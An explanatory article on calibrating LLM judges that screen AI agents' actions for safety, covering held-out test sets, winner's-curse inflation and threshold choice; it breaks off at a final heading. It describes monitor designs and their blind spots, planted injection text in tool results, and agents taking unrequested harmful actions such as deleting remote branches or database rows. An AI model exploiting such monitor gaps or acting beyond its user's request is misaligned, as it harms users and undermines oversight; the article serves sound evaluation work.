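# Calibrating LLM judges for safety decisions: separate test data, representative corpora and claims of generalisation

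## What is an LLM judge of agent behaviour, and what does it mean to calibrate one?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to grade another system's output. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to run commands, edit files and call web services on a user's behalf. A judge of agent behaviour reads what the agent did or is about to do and classifies it as safe or unsafe. Calibrating the judge usually means adjusting it until its classifications agree with the labels people gave the same cases.

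Companies turned to such judges partly because people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions stop checking them carefully. Claude Code, a coding agent, originally asked for its user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them. A model needs only some computation to run the same check on every command.

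### What the judge reads and what it returns

A trajectory is the record of one agent run. It contains the user's request, the agent's actions, and whatever its tools returned, such as the contents of a file or the output of a command. In *ATBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 trajectories, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) ask a judge to read each trajectory in full and give one verdict on it. They chose whole runs because some risks appear only over several steps, for instance when an agent misuses a permission it obtained much earlier.

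Judges that guard a live agent usually rule on one action at a time, and they differ in how much of the record they receive. The judge in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the exact commands), but not the rest of the trajectory. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue for its action, and removes tool results because a web page or file may contain text planted by an attacker. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the judge's input doesn't show whether the agent found the ID in a query or made it up. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the judge now also receives some context from outside the conversation, including whether a code repository is public or private and, before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the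 state of the repository. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents a similar judge for the coding agent Codex, which receives tool outputs and the agent's visible updates but not its hidden reasoning. A human labeller with the full trajectory may therefore call an action unsafe based on evidence that one judge had and another did not.

The judge returns a verdict or a score. Auto mode's judge first outputs just yes or no on whether to block an action, and reasons at length only if the answer was yes. The Codex reviewer returns a decision with a rationale. Other judges return a number, and a score at or above a threshold counts as "unsafe". Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe actions but also stops more safe ones.

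A verdict can stop an action before it runs. In both products, a denial goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer route. A verdict can also bring in a person, as when auto mode halts the agent and turns to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent continued by a safer path after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

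A judge can also be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, in which case nobody acts on a single verdict. Anthropic had a model re-grade user sessions on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At severity 7 or above, the level of deleting rows from a production database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. A safety pipeline had already flagged all of these sessions, so neither percentage is a rate for ordinary use. OpenAI used a sample closer to ordinary use before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking. It took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically.

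The same mistake has different consequences in these settings. When the judge blocks actions, a miss can mean a lost database, while a false alarm usually means one retry. When it refers cases to people, false alarms use up the reviewers' attention. When it is used to estimate a rate, individual mistakes hardly matter as long as someone knows how many misses and false alarms it makes.

### Why the text of the command is not enough

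In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If the user had listed those remote branches and asked the agent to delete them, the same command would have been authorised. A filter that matches the text of commands produces the same result in both cases, but a semantic judge, which classifies by meaning, has to connect the command to what the user said.

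Anthropic tested a judge that saw only tool calls, without the user's messages. It let through the fewest dangerous actions of any variant, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI say their reviewer approves nominally risky actions when the user explicitly requests them.

But the operator limits what a user can authorise. Auto mode now has "hard denies", which are actions the judge is supposed to refuse even when the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Whether an action is unsafe therefore depends on a written policy as well as on the request, so the people who label examples need to work from the same policy as the judge.

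### Counting the judge's errors

Suppose a team wants a judge for a coding agent. The numbers here are invented. Reviewers label 200 of the agent's actions, 50 as unsafe and 150 as safe, and the team tunes the judge on them. Reviewers then label 200 new actions of the same kind, again finding 50 unsafe and 150 safe, and the team runs the finished judge on them.

| True label | Tuned-on actions: flagged | Tuned-on actions: passed | Fresh actions: flagged | Fresh actions: passed |
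|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (50) | 46 | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| Safe (150) | 6 | 144 | 9 | 141 |

A confusion matrix is a table that compares the judge's verdicts with the true labels. The usual rates all come from its cells, with "unsafe" as the positive class.

| Rate | Definition | Tuned-on | Fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of unsafe cases that the judge flags | 0.92 | 0.80 |
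| False-negative rate | one minus sensitivity | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Specificity | share of safe cases that the judge lets pass | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| False-positive rate | one minus specificity | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are unsafe | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy | share of all cases with the right verdict | 0.95 | 0.905 |

Accuracy is the most quoted figure but the least useful for safety, because it counts misses and false alarms together. Li and colleagues tested models on a benchmark split almost evenly between safe and unsafe trajectories. LlamaGuard3-8B, a Meta model built to screen for unsafe content, reached 53.1% accuracy and 85.7% precision with a recall of only 3.8%. It flagged almost nothing, so nearly all its correct answers came from the safe half of the benchmark. Among stronger models, GPT-5.4 had 87.1% recall and 68.5% precision, while Gemini 3 Flash had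 71.0% recall and 79.3% precision. Gemini was slightly more accurate overall, but a team mainly worried about missing an unsafe action might still prefer GPT-5.4.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of unsafe cases among all the cases the judge scores. The base rate in the invented example is 25%, far higher than one would expect from a working agent. If the same judge scored 10,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe, with sensitivity still at 0.80 and specificity at 0.94, as on the fresh actions, it would flag 80 of the unsafe actions and 594 of the 9,900 safe ones. Its precision would fall from 0.82 to 0.12. It would flag 6.7% of all actions, so using the flag rate to estimate misbehaviour would overstate the true rate of 1%.

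### Three meanings of "calibration"

Most people who build LLM judges and talk about "calibration" mean fitting the judge to human labels. They change how the judge behaves by adjusting the prompt, the examples in it, the underlying model or the threshold until the verdicts match the labels.

Statisticians more often mean something else by the word, namely that stated confidence should match the hit rate. Of all the actions to which a judge assigns a 90% probability of being unsafe, about 90% should be unsafe. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the N labelled actions into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps:

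ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b / N) × |u_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of actions in the bin, u_b the share of them that are truly unsafe and p_b their mean stated probability. If 40 of 200 actions carry a mean probability of 0.90 and only 28 of them are unsafe, the gap is 0.20 and the bin adds 0.04 to the total. A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides the judge's raw log-odds z by a single number T, fitted on labelled data:

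p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

With T = 2, a stated 0.90 becomes 0.75. But every probability stays on the same side of 0.5, so with the threshold at 0.5 no verdict changes, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A judge with good confidence calibration may still not be useful. If a judge answered "25%" for every action in the invented example, it would have an expected calibration error of zero but could not tell any two actions apart.

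In a third usage, calibration means measuring the judge's errors without changing the judge, so that an analyst can correct a reported rate such as the 6.7% above. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) have humans and the judge both label a "calibration dataset", estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from it, and use those estimates to adjust the raw rate. (Their positive class is a correct answer rather than an unsafe action, so their "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.) "Correction sample" is a less confusing name for such data, because the examples must not have been used for fitting and must come from the target population, meaning the agents, tasks and users that the rate describes. A team that reused the 200 actions it had tuned on would put a sensitivity of 0.92 into the correction, when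 the judge's sensitivity on new actions is nearer 0.80.

The word "calibration" makes some papers hard to interpret. In *Dr-CiK* (2026), a forecasting benchmark that uses LLM judges to check its own tasks, the developers refined each judge's prompt until it was at least as strict as the human majority "on the calibration set". They also compare the judges with humans on a "held-out calibration set". It is unclear from that phrase whether the developers had access to the second set while they were editing the prompts.

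### One calibration loop, step by step

Wahi (2026) describes the basic fitting loop in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*: running the judge on expert-labelled items, computing its agreement with the labels, analysing the mismatches, changing the prompt and repeating.

In the invented example, the team runs a first version of the judge on all 200 labelled actions and reads every case where the judge disagrees with the label. The judge might have passed a deletion of remote branches because the user had said "clean up", so the team adds a sentence to the prompt saying that a general request does not authorise deletion on a shared server. It might also have flagged the removal of temporary files that the agent itself had created minutes earlier, so the team adds another sentence exempting such files. If the judge returns a score, the team may move the threshold instead. The team then runs all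 200 actions again, since an edit that corrects one verdict can make another wrong, and repeats the process until agreement stops rising. The 46 correct flags and 6 false alarms are the counts after the last round.

*AutoRefine* (2026) automates these steps for judges of code changes. For each disagreement, a second language model reads the judge's reasoning alongside the label and proposes edits. Every new reason to fail a change must come with a reason to pass one, which keeps the judge from drifting towards rejecting everything. The loop tracks Scott's π, which corrects raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance. A judge that always gives the more common verdict scores zero or less. The loop ran for at most five rounds, on 125 to 127 code changes.

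Progress in calibrating a judge can be slow. Wahi ran six rounds on a judge that rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5. In the first round, the judge matched the reference score exactly on 25 directories. The next four rounds revised the scoring rubric, with tighter definitions and caps for known defects, but exact matches stayed between 23 and 25. The sixth round changed only the order of the output, so that the judge wrote its reasons before its score, and exact matches rose from 23 to 28. This was a single run, and engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to their scores supplied the other 39 labels, so the result is only weak evidence that output order matters.

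The agreement figure can also improve while the judge gets worse. In an early prototype of Wahi's, the program that rewrote the prompt replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer had the expected format, so the scoring script filled in a 3 everywhere. Because 3 was close to the human scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The program adopted the new prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake. The procedure in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) guards against such accidents by having a person inspect the record of how the judge reached its answers after each change, before interpreting the metrics. The changes stop when agreement with an expert "gold set" no longer improves or reaches the level of agreement between humans. The same gold set is therefore used both to guide the edits and to measure agreement.

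### The calibration set and the test set

A judge's calibration set consists of all the labelled examples that influenced any choice about the judge. It includes examples that led to an edit and those used only to pick the threshold, the underlying model or the winning prompt. *AutoRefine* reserves a separate validation split for choosing the final prompt, and by this definition that split is also calibration data. The test set consists of labelled examples that influenced none of these choices, and the judge's reported error rates should come from it.

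*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, used a simple form of this division. It revised its judge's prompt in at most two rounds on 20 pairs of responses, froze the prompt, and then scored the judge once on 179 pairs that had been locked until then. The labels were not fully independent, however, because the annotators had seen an earlier judge's assessments while they worked.

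In the invented example, the first 200 actions are the calibration set and the second 200 are the test set. The calibration figures show that the team's edits worked on the cases that prompted them, but they overstate the judge's accuracy because the team kept whichever wording suited those cases. Someone deciding whether the agent may run unattended needs the test figures, in which the judge misses 10 unsafe actions in 50 instead of 4. If the team reads those ten misses and rewrites the prompt to catch them, the second 200 actions become part of the calibration set, and the team will need newly labelled actions before it can report an error rate again.

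## Why does a judge look better on the examples used to tune it?

In the invented example, the judge caught 46 of the 50 unsafe actions the team had tuned it on, but only 40 of 50 new ones. One cause of such a gap is fitting. The team edits the prompt to fix particular errors, and some edits work only on the actions that led to them. The other cause is selection. The team tries several versions of the judge and keeps the one that scores best, but each score is partly luck. Selection therefore inflates the chosen version's score even if all the versions are equally good and no edit refers to a labelled case.

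### Edits that fit particular cases

Suppose the judge has passed three unsafe deletions of remote branches. The team could add to the prompt the earlier example's sentence that a general request does not authorise such deletions. It could instead add a rule that deleting any branch whose name starts with "release/" is unsafe, because all three branches had such names. Or it could add the three commands as examples, with their correct verdicts. Any of these edits may correct all three verdicts and so raise agreement on the 200 labelled actions by the same amount, but only the sentence about general requests is likely to help much with new actions.

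Wahi treats examples as a greater risk than instructions because an example can overfit by copying a labelled case, while an instruction can overfit only by being too narrow. His prompt-rewriting system therefore rejects any edit that repeats about ten or more consecutive words from a labelled case or contains an identifier found in only one case. It also limits the number of edits per round, since a loop that can add text freely will eventually "encode the training set one narrow rule at a time".

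A rule can be specific without being overfitted. If company policy limits uploads to 500 MB, the instruction "flag any upload larger than 500 MB" is correct for every action the judge will see. If the team picked 500 MB because three missed uploads happened to exceed it, the instruction describes only those three uploads. Wahi's test is whether the rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the set. The wording may be identical either way, so someone who reads only the finished prompt can't always tell whether the rule is overfitted.

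### The best of twenty equal prompts

Selection is easiest to see without any fitting. Suppose the team writes twenty prompts before anyone has looked at the labels, and all twenty have a true sensitivity of 0.80. It then runs each prompt on the 50 unsafe actions. The observed sensitivity of any one prompt varies by chance, with a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.057

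A typical prompt catches 40 of the 50, and 37 or 43 would be unremarkable. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of twenty independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winning prompt's measured sensitivity is therefore about 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.057 = 0.91. The exact binomial calculation gives 0.90, or 45 of 50. On new actions, the winning prompt will catch 80%, like the other nineteen. In about three cases out of ten, the winner would catch 46 or more of the original 50, so selection alone could produce the whole gap in the running example.

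Each of the twenty scores is an unbiased estimate of that prompt's sensitivity, but the team introduces bias by reporting only the highest, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn social scientists about it in almost the same setting, where a researcher compares prompts on labelled texts and keeps the best.

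The size of the effect depends much more on the number of labels than on the number of prompts. The table gives the winning prompt's expected measured sensitivity when every prompt has a true sensitivity of 0.80 and the scores are independent.

| Unsafe cases with labels | 1 prompt | 5 prompts | 20 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
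| 800 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

These values use the normal approximation, which makes the 50-case entries for 20 and 100 prompts about 0.01 too high. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the inflation, whereas going from 20 prompts to 100 increases it by only a third. Only unsafe cases count towards sensitivity. The team in the example has 200 labels, but 150 are for safe actions, which leaves 50 unsafe cases and puts the team in the top row of the table.

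Real prompts are rarely independent. If eighteen of the twenty are rewordings of one text, they will mostly miss the same actions, so luck will inflate the winner's score less. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) splits the error in each prompt's score into two parts. One part is shared because every prompt is tested on the same items. If the 50 unsafe actions happen to be easy, for example, every prompt scores too high. This shared error doesn't affect which prompt wins, and it averages to zero over many samples. On average, only the other part, the error specific to each prompt, inflates the winner's score. Its variance is half the variance of the difference between two prompts' scores.

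For equally good prompts, this leads to a rule that a team can apply to its own records. If two prompts typically disagree on a share d of the n unsafe cases, the best of K prompts will look too good by about

inflation ≈ κ × √(d / 2n)

where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, 1.87 for twenty. Independent prompts with a sensitivity of 0.80 disagree on 32% of unsafe cases, which gives back the 0.11 from before. Rewordings that disagree on only 8% give 0.05, and the winner shows 0.85 instead of 0.91.

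Prompts also differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score does some good. Suppose the twenty prompts' true sensitivities have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the scores add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.057. In Hu and Tang's model, the real share of the winner's lead over the average is the variance of the true values divided by the total variance, here 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0032), or 22%. The winner would score about 0.92 but have a true sensitivity of about 0.83, which is still better than average.

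Many teams change one sentence of the prompt at a time instead of comparing twenty prompts. They run the labelled actions again after each edit and keep it if the score went up. This is also selection, because the team keeps lucky edits and discards unlucky ones. Suppose an edit lowers the judge's true sensitivity by 0.04 and the measured difference has a standard error of 0.04. The edit will look like an improvement about one time in six, and when it does, the measured gain will be 0.02 on average. Harmful edits may well be common. When Hu and Tang had language models rewrite instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites after the first round improved on the instruction they replaced.

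Randomness in the judge's output can inflate its score further. If the same prompt gives slightly different verdicts each time, a team that runs it five times and reports the best run has selected the highest of five scores. Fang and colleagues recommend averaging repeated runs, which reduces the noise from the model, but the result still depends on which 50 unsafe actions the team happened to label.

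### Choosing a threshold or a judge model

This problem also affects conventional classifiers, where a training algorithm fits most of the parameters and a researcher picks the few remaining settings by comparing scores. Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied it in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. In one experiment with artificial data, they trained on 256 points and chose two settings by the error on a validation set of 64 further points, then repeated this with 100 different validation sets. The validation error for any fixed pair of settings was about right on average, but the lowest validation error, which decided the choice, was "strongly biased". When the validation set had 256 points instead of 64, the chosen settings were much closer to the best ones.

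Too much searching can also make the classifier itself worse. Cawley and Talbot drew a thousand samples of 64 points and, on each, adjusted the classifier's settings step by step to reduce a cross-validation error (the average error on parts of the sample left out of training in turn). That error fell throughout, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the settings began to fit chance features of the sample. A team that keeps revising its judge because the agreement figure is still rising slowly may also be making the judge worse.

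They conclude that this kind of overfitting is possible whenever someone directly optimises a score computed on a finite sample, and that it is worst with few data and many settings. A judge's threshold and its underlying model are both such settings. If a team compares five models that each have a true sensitivity of 0.80, the best scorer will have a measured sensitivity of up to 0.87 on the 50 unsafe actions, as in the table. Models from different developers probably share fewer mistakes than rewordings of one prompt do, so the inflation may be close to the full 0.07.

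Setting one threshold on one finished judge inflates its measured performance only slightly. Suppose the team lowers the threshold until the judge flags exactly 46 of the 50 unsafe actions. The 50 known scores divide the scale into 51 intervals, and the score of a new unsafe action is equally likely to fall into any of them. Forty-six of the intervals lie above the threshold, so the expected sensitivity on new actions is 46/51, or 0.90, rather than the 0.92 measured on the tuning examples. The inflation grows when the team searches over models, prompts and thresholds together. Five models, four prompts and ten thresholds make 200 candidates, although these add much less inflation than 200 independent prompts would, because neighbouring thresholds give nearly the same verdicts.

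### A guarantee that editing breaks

So far the figures have been averages. One can also ask how far the winner's score could plausibly be from the truth. Suppose the team fixes K prompts before it sees the labels, and the n labelled cases are independent draws from the population of interest. For one prompt with true sensitivity p and observed sensitivity p̂, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error of ε or more:

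P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The chance that at least one of the K prompts has such an error can't exceed the sum of the K separate chances, which is at most 2K exp(−2nε²). This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, all K scores lie within ε of their true values. The winner is one of the K, so the limit applies to it however the team chose it. For n = 50 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.19 for a single prompt and 0.26 for twenty. A winning score of 0.91 among twenty prompts is therefore compatible with a true sensitivity of 0.65. The limit is loose because it allows for any true sensitivity and any correlation between the prompts. But ε grows slowly with K, which appears inside a logarithm, so even a thousand prompts raise ε only to 0.33.

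The derivation fails once the team writes a new prompt after reading the errors of the last one. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a prompt that was fixed independently of the labelled cases, and this prompt depends on them. If a prompt misses 40 of 200 unsafe cases, the team might paste all 40 missed commands into a new prompt with an instruction to flag them. Suppose the new prompt then catches all 200. If those exact commands never come up again and the examples teach the judge nothing else, its sensitivity on new actions is still 0.80. The measured sensitivity of 1.00 is therefore 0.20 too high, although the formula, with K = 2 prompts and n = 200 cases, would put the error at no more than 0.10.

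Significance tests have the same weakness. Hu and Tang tried several rules for accepting a rewritten prompt, including McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same items. They point out that the test's error rate is guaranteed only for one fixed candidate on fresh items. Picking the best of several candidates before testing, or reusing the same items in the next round, removes that guarantee.

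The formula would hold if K counted every prompt the team might have written in response to any pattern of errors. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) does this for an image classifier with a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens (words or parts of words). There are 49,408²⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens. With 50 labels, ε comes to about 1.5, which is useless for a quantity that can't exceed 1.

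Using a language model to assign each possible prompt a probability in advance gives a tighter limit on the error rate. The more ordinary a prompt's wording, the smaller the allowance for error. This works well with thousands of examples, but Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, note that it gives nothing useful below about 1,000. They improved it by telling the language model what the prompts were for. On a task of recognising hate speech, with 150 to 300 examples, their best result put the error rate below 0.468 with 90% confidence, which is of very little use as a guarantee for a safety judge. The measured error on test data was 0.112.

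### Does a prompt have enough adjustable parts to overfit?

Some people doubt that tuning a prompt can cause much overfitting. A neural network with millions of adjustable weights can memorise its training data, but a prompt is only a few sentences long, and tuning it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Akinwande and colleagues offer good evidence for this view. They built prompts for an image classifier one token at a time, each time adding the token that most improved training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, these prompts had an error of 2.3% on the training images and 2.8% on the test images. When the researchers replaced some of the training labels with random ones, training and test accuracy fell together, because the prompts could not memorise the false labels.

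Madras and colleagues' results also suggest that short, general prompts are safer. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had an error of 13.1% on the examples used to tune it and 11.2% on test data. A much longer prompt, tuned only for accuracy, listed race, religion and other characteristics and mentioned an intent to cause harm. Its error was 8.7% on the tuning examples and 14.1% on test data. The confidence intervals of the test errors overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish which prompt is better, but the results are consistent with the idea that a four-word question has little room for the details of particular cases.

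But a judge of agent actions usually needs a longer prompt than that. The prompt may contain a written policy, exceptions and worked examples, so it has plenty of room for narrow rules and copied commands.

The good results on CIFAR-10 also depended on a large training set. With only 20 images per class (200 in all), the same search produced a training error of 2.0% and a test error of 13.8%. Akinwande and colleagues also trained a simple classifier directly on the image model's features, which gave it many more numbers to adjust. Its training error was zero and its test error was 3.8%. The prompt had fewer adjustable parts, but the gap between its training and test errors was three times as wide. Cawley and Talbot saw overfitting with very few settings. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training cases, they compared a classifier with 2 settings and a more flexible version with 14. The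 flexible version looked better on the score used to choose the settings, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version.

The objection also doesn't account for selection. The team wrote the twenty prompts in the example before seeing any labels, so the prompts can't encode any of the cases. Even if each prompt were only five words long, the best one would still score 0.91. Fang and colleagues write that the bias "does not depend on model training". It comes from using the same labels to choose the best prompt and to report how good it is.

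A small set of labelled examples makes the choice between prompts unreliable. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studied systems that check whether evidence supports a claim. Two sets of prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracy differed by 8.34 percentage points on 120 other examples. With 24 examples and an accuracy near two thirds, the standard error is almost 10 points, so a real difference of about 8 points can easily disappear or reverse.

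*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that used 24 validation tasks to improve an agent's prompt. The best prompt raised the average score on 500 test tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks. The researchers attribute the gap to choosing the prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge, not to memorised answers. If they are right, a shorter prompt would not have closed the gap.

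## How large is the inflation where it has been measured?

The calculations so far estimate the inflation a team should expect under stated assumptions. Measuring it requires two scores for the same judge, one on the examples used to develop it and one on examples that played no part in its development. People who build judges rarely publish both. One of the few direct comparisons comes from research on text generation, and the judge in it does not assess safety.

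### Judges scored on tuning data and on new data

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had nine language models turn short lists of facts into sentences, and a judge rated each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to its list. The researchers labelled 540 texts themselves and repeatedly edited the judge's prompt, running it on DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, to bring the ratings closer to their labels. They then froze the prompt, labelled another 108 texts, and ran the prompt on both samples with DeepSeek and four other models.

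They measured agreement with weighted kappa. Like Scott's π, it corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, but it also penalises a rating more the further it is from the label.

| Judge model | Kappa, tuning (540) | Kappa, held-out (108) | Exact match, tuning | Exact match, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
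| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

Only DeepSeek's agreement fell substantially, and Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting. The other four models' results strengthen that suspicion, because all five should have done worse if the 108 new texts had been harder in general. Instead, those four matched the labels exactly on 3 to 6% more of the texts. Perhaps the edits that explained the guidelines helped every model, while those that corrected DeepSeek's mistakes helped only on the texts where it had made them. Kimi's stable kappa doesn't show that tuning is harmless, because nobody had edited the prompt in response to Kimi's errors.

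The size of DeepSeek's fall is very uncertain. Weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation coefficient, so its standard error on 108 texts is about 0.08, and the true fall could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.38. Exact matches fell by 6.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so chance could easily produce a fall of that size. Randomness in the model's output adds a little more noise. When the researchers ran one prompt twice on the tuning sample, DeepSeek's kappa was 0.592 and then 0.568.

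The two samples may also contain different mixes of texts. The researchers tried to balance both by the ratings DeepSeek had given with an early prompt, but DeepSeek had rarely given the larger models a 1. Only 66 of the 540 tuning texts had that rating, instead of the intended 180. The held-out sample probably came closer to its target because it needed only one text for each combination of language, model size and so on, while the tuning sample needed five. If DeepSeek is often wrong when it gives a larger model a 1, a higher share of such texts would lower its kappa on the held-out sample even without overfitting.

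The study tested whether models restate false facts less faithfully than true ones, and the choice of judge affected this main result. The difference was 0.177 points with DeepSeek as judge and 0.049 with Kimi. On the tuning sample, 80.9% of DeepSeek's ratings were within one point of the label, so there was little indication of the problem. The researchers chose Kimi partly because its agreement held up on the 108 texts, so those texts are no longer a clean test set for Kimi. However, choosing among five models for agreement and cost adds little inflation here.

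Other judge projects have too few labels to measure a gap. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 30 labelled samples, 20 for a program that inserts labelled examples into the judge's prompt and 10 for validation. Average alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Both figures come from the 10 validation samples, so they measure the gain from tuning but not how much the tuning score overstated that gain.

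Wahi scored all six rounds of the calibration described earlier on the same 54 code directories and held none out, so the last round's five extra matches are a gain on tuning data. The last round's score was 5.9 percentage points above the average of all six. If the six versions were equally good and any two typically differed on a fifth of the directories, then by the rule in the previous section the best would lead the average by about 5.5 points through selection alone. Earlier researchers had recommended asking a judge for its reasons before its score, so the change may well have helped, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

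A separate comparison in the same paper does show a gap. Wahi tuned the judge on 15 directories, where it matched the human scores on 12 (80%). With the same prompt, it matched 28 of all 54 (51.9%). If the 15 are among the 54, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). This 39-point difference is too large to put down to chance, even with so few directories. But the labels for the other 39 came from a model rather than engineers, which may be why the judge agreed with them less often. Wahi had also seen the overall score on all 54 after every round. Elsewhere he says the tuning subset had ten cases.

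Tuning doesn't always produce a visible gap between scores on the tuning cases and scores on held-out cases. On a suite of 100 contract cases, Wahi had a program improve an agent's prompt using 81 cases and held out the other 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases and by 10.5 points on the 19. He considers this his only result that supports a claim of generalisation. It's still weak evidence, because a rise of 10.5 points on 19 cases amounts to two cases.

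### Choosing only a threshold

All these comparisons combine the effects of prompt edits, selection and differences between samples. Medical researchers have measured the effect of choosing a threshold separately. The PHQ-9 is a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and people who score at or above a cut-off count as possible cases. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) combined 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression according to diagnostic interviews. The researchers treated these participants as an entire population, so they knew the true sensitivity and specificity of every cut-off. A cut-off of 8 had the highest sum of the two, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%.

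They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes. In each sample, they picked the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity and recorded both rates on the same participants, as many small studies do. They also recorded both rates at the fixed cut-off of 8. The table gives the average difference from the true rates at 8, in percentage points.

| Participants | Expected cases | Sensitivity, chosen cut-off | Specificity, chosen cut-off | Sensitivity, fixed at 8 | Specificity, fixed at 8 |
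|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| 200 | about 20 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 500 | about 50 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | about 100 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The two procedures differ only in whether the researchers looked at a sample's labels before setting the cut-off. Both use the same questionnaire, participants and interview results, and every sample comes from the population that supplies the true rates, so harder cases or different labels can't explain the 6.4 points.

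The 6.4 points understate the problem, because Levis and colleagues compare each sample's result with the true accuracy of the best cut-off, 8. Only 17% of the samples of 100 picked 8, and the rest picked cut-offs anywhere from 2 to 21. No other cut-off has a higher true sum of sensitivity and specificity than 8, so the sum measured in samples of 100 was on average at least 7.0 points too high for the cut-off the sample had picked. Measured sensitivity was too high on average even in the samples that picked 8, presumably because samples tend to pick 8 when their cases happen to score well above it.

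The error is mainly in sensitivity, largely because only a tenth of the participants are cases. A team calibrating a judge of agent actions will usually have the same imbalance. The running example has 50 unsafe actions, which corresponds to the row for 500 participants, where the inflation was 2.2 points. The earlier calculation for a single threshold gave almost the same inflation, with a measured sensitivity of 0.92 and an expected 0.90. Levis and colleagues cite an earlier resampling study of a postnatal depression questionnaire, which found inflation of 7 points with 100 participants and 1 point with 1,000. Neither study covers prompt editing or comparing models, which would add to the inflation.

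Chance also affects which threshold looks best. Many researchers have concluded that particular groups of patients need their own PHQ-9 cut-off, but Levis and colleagues point out that small samples from a single population also produce widely different cut-offs. If a team has only 20 or 30 unsafe actions per agent and finds a different best threshold for each agent, those differences may also be due to chance.

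### Guardrail models on public and new prompts

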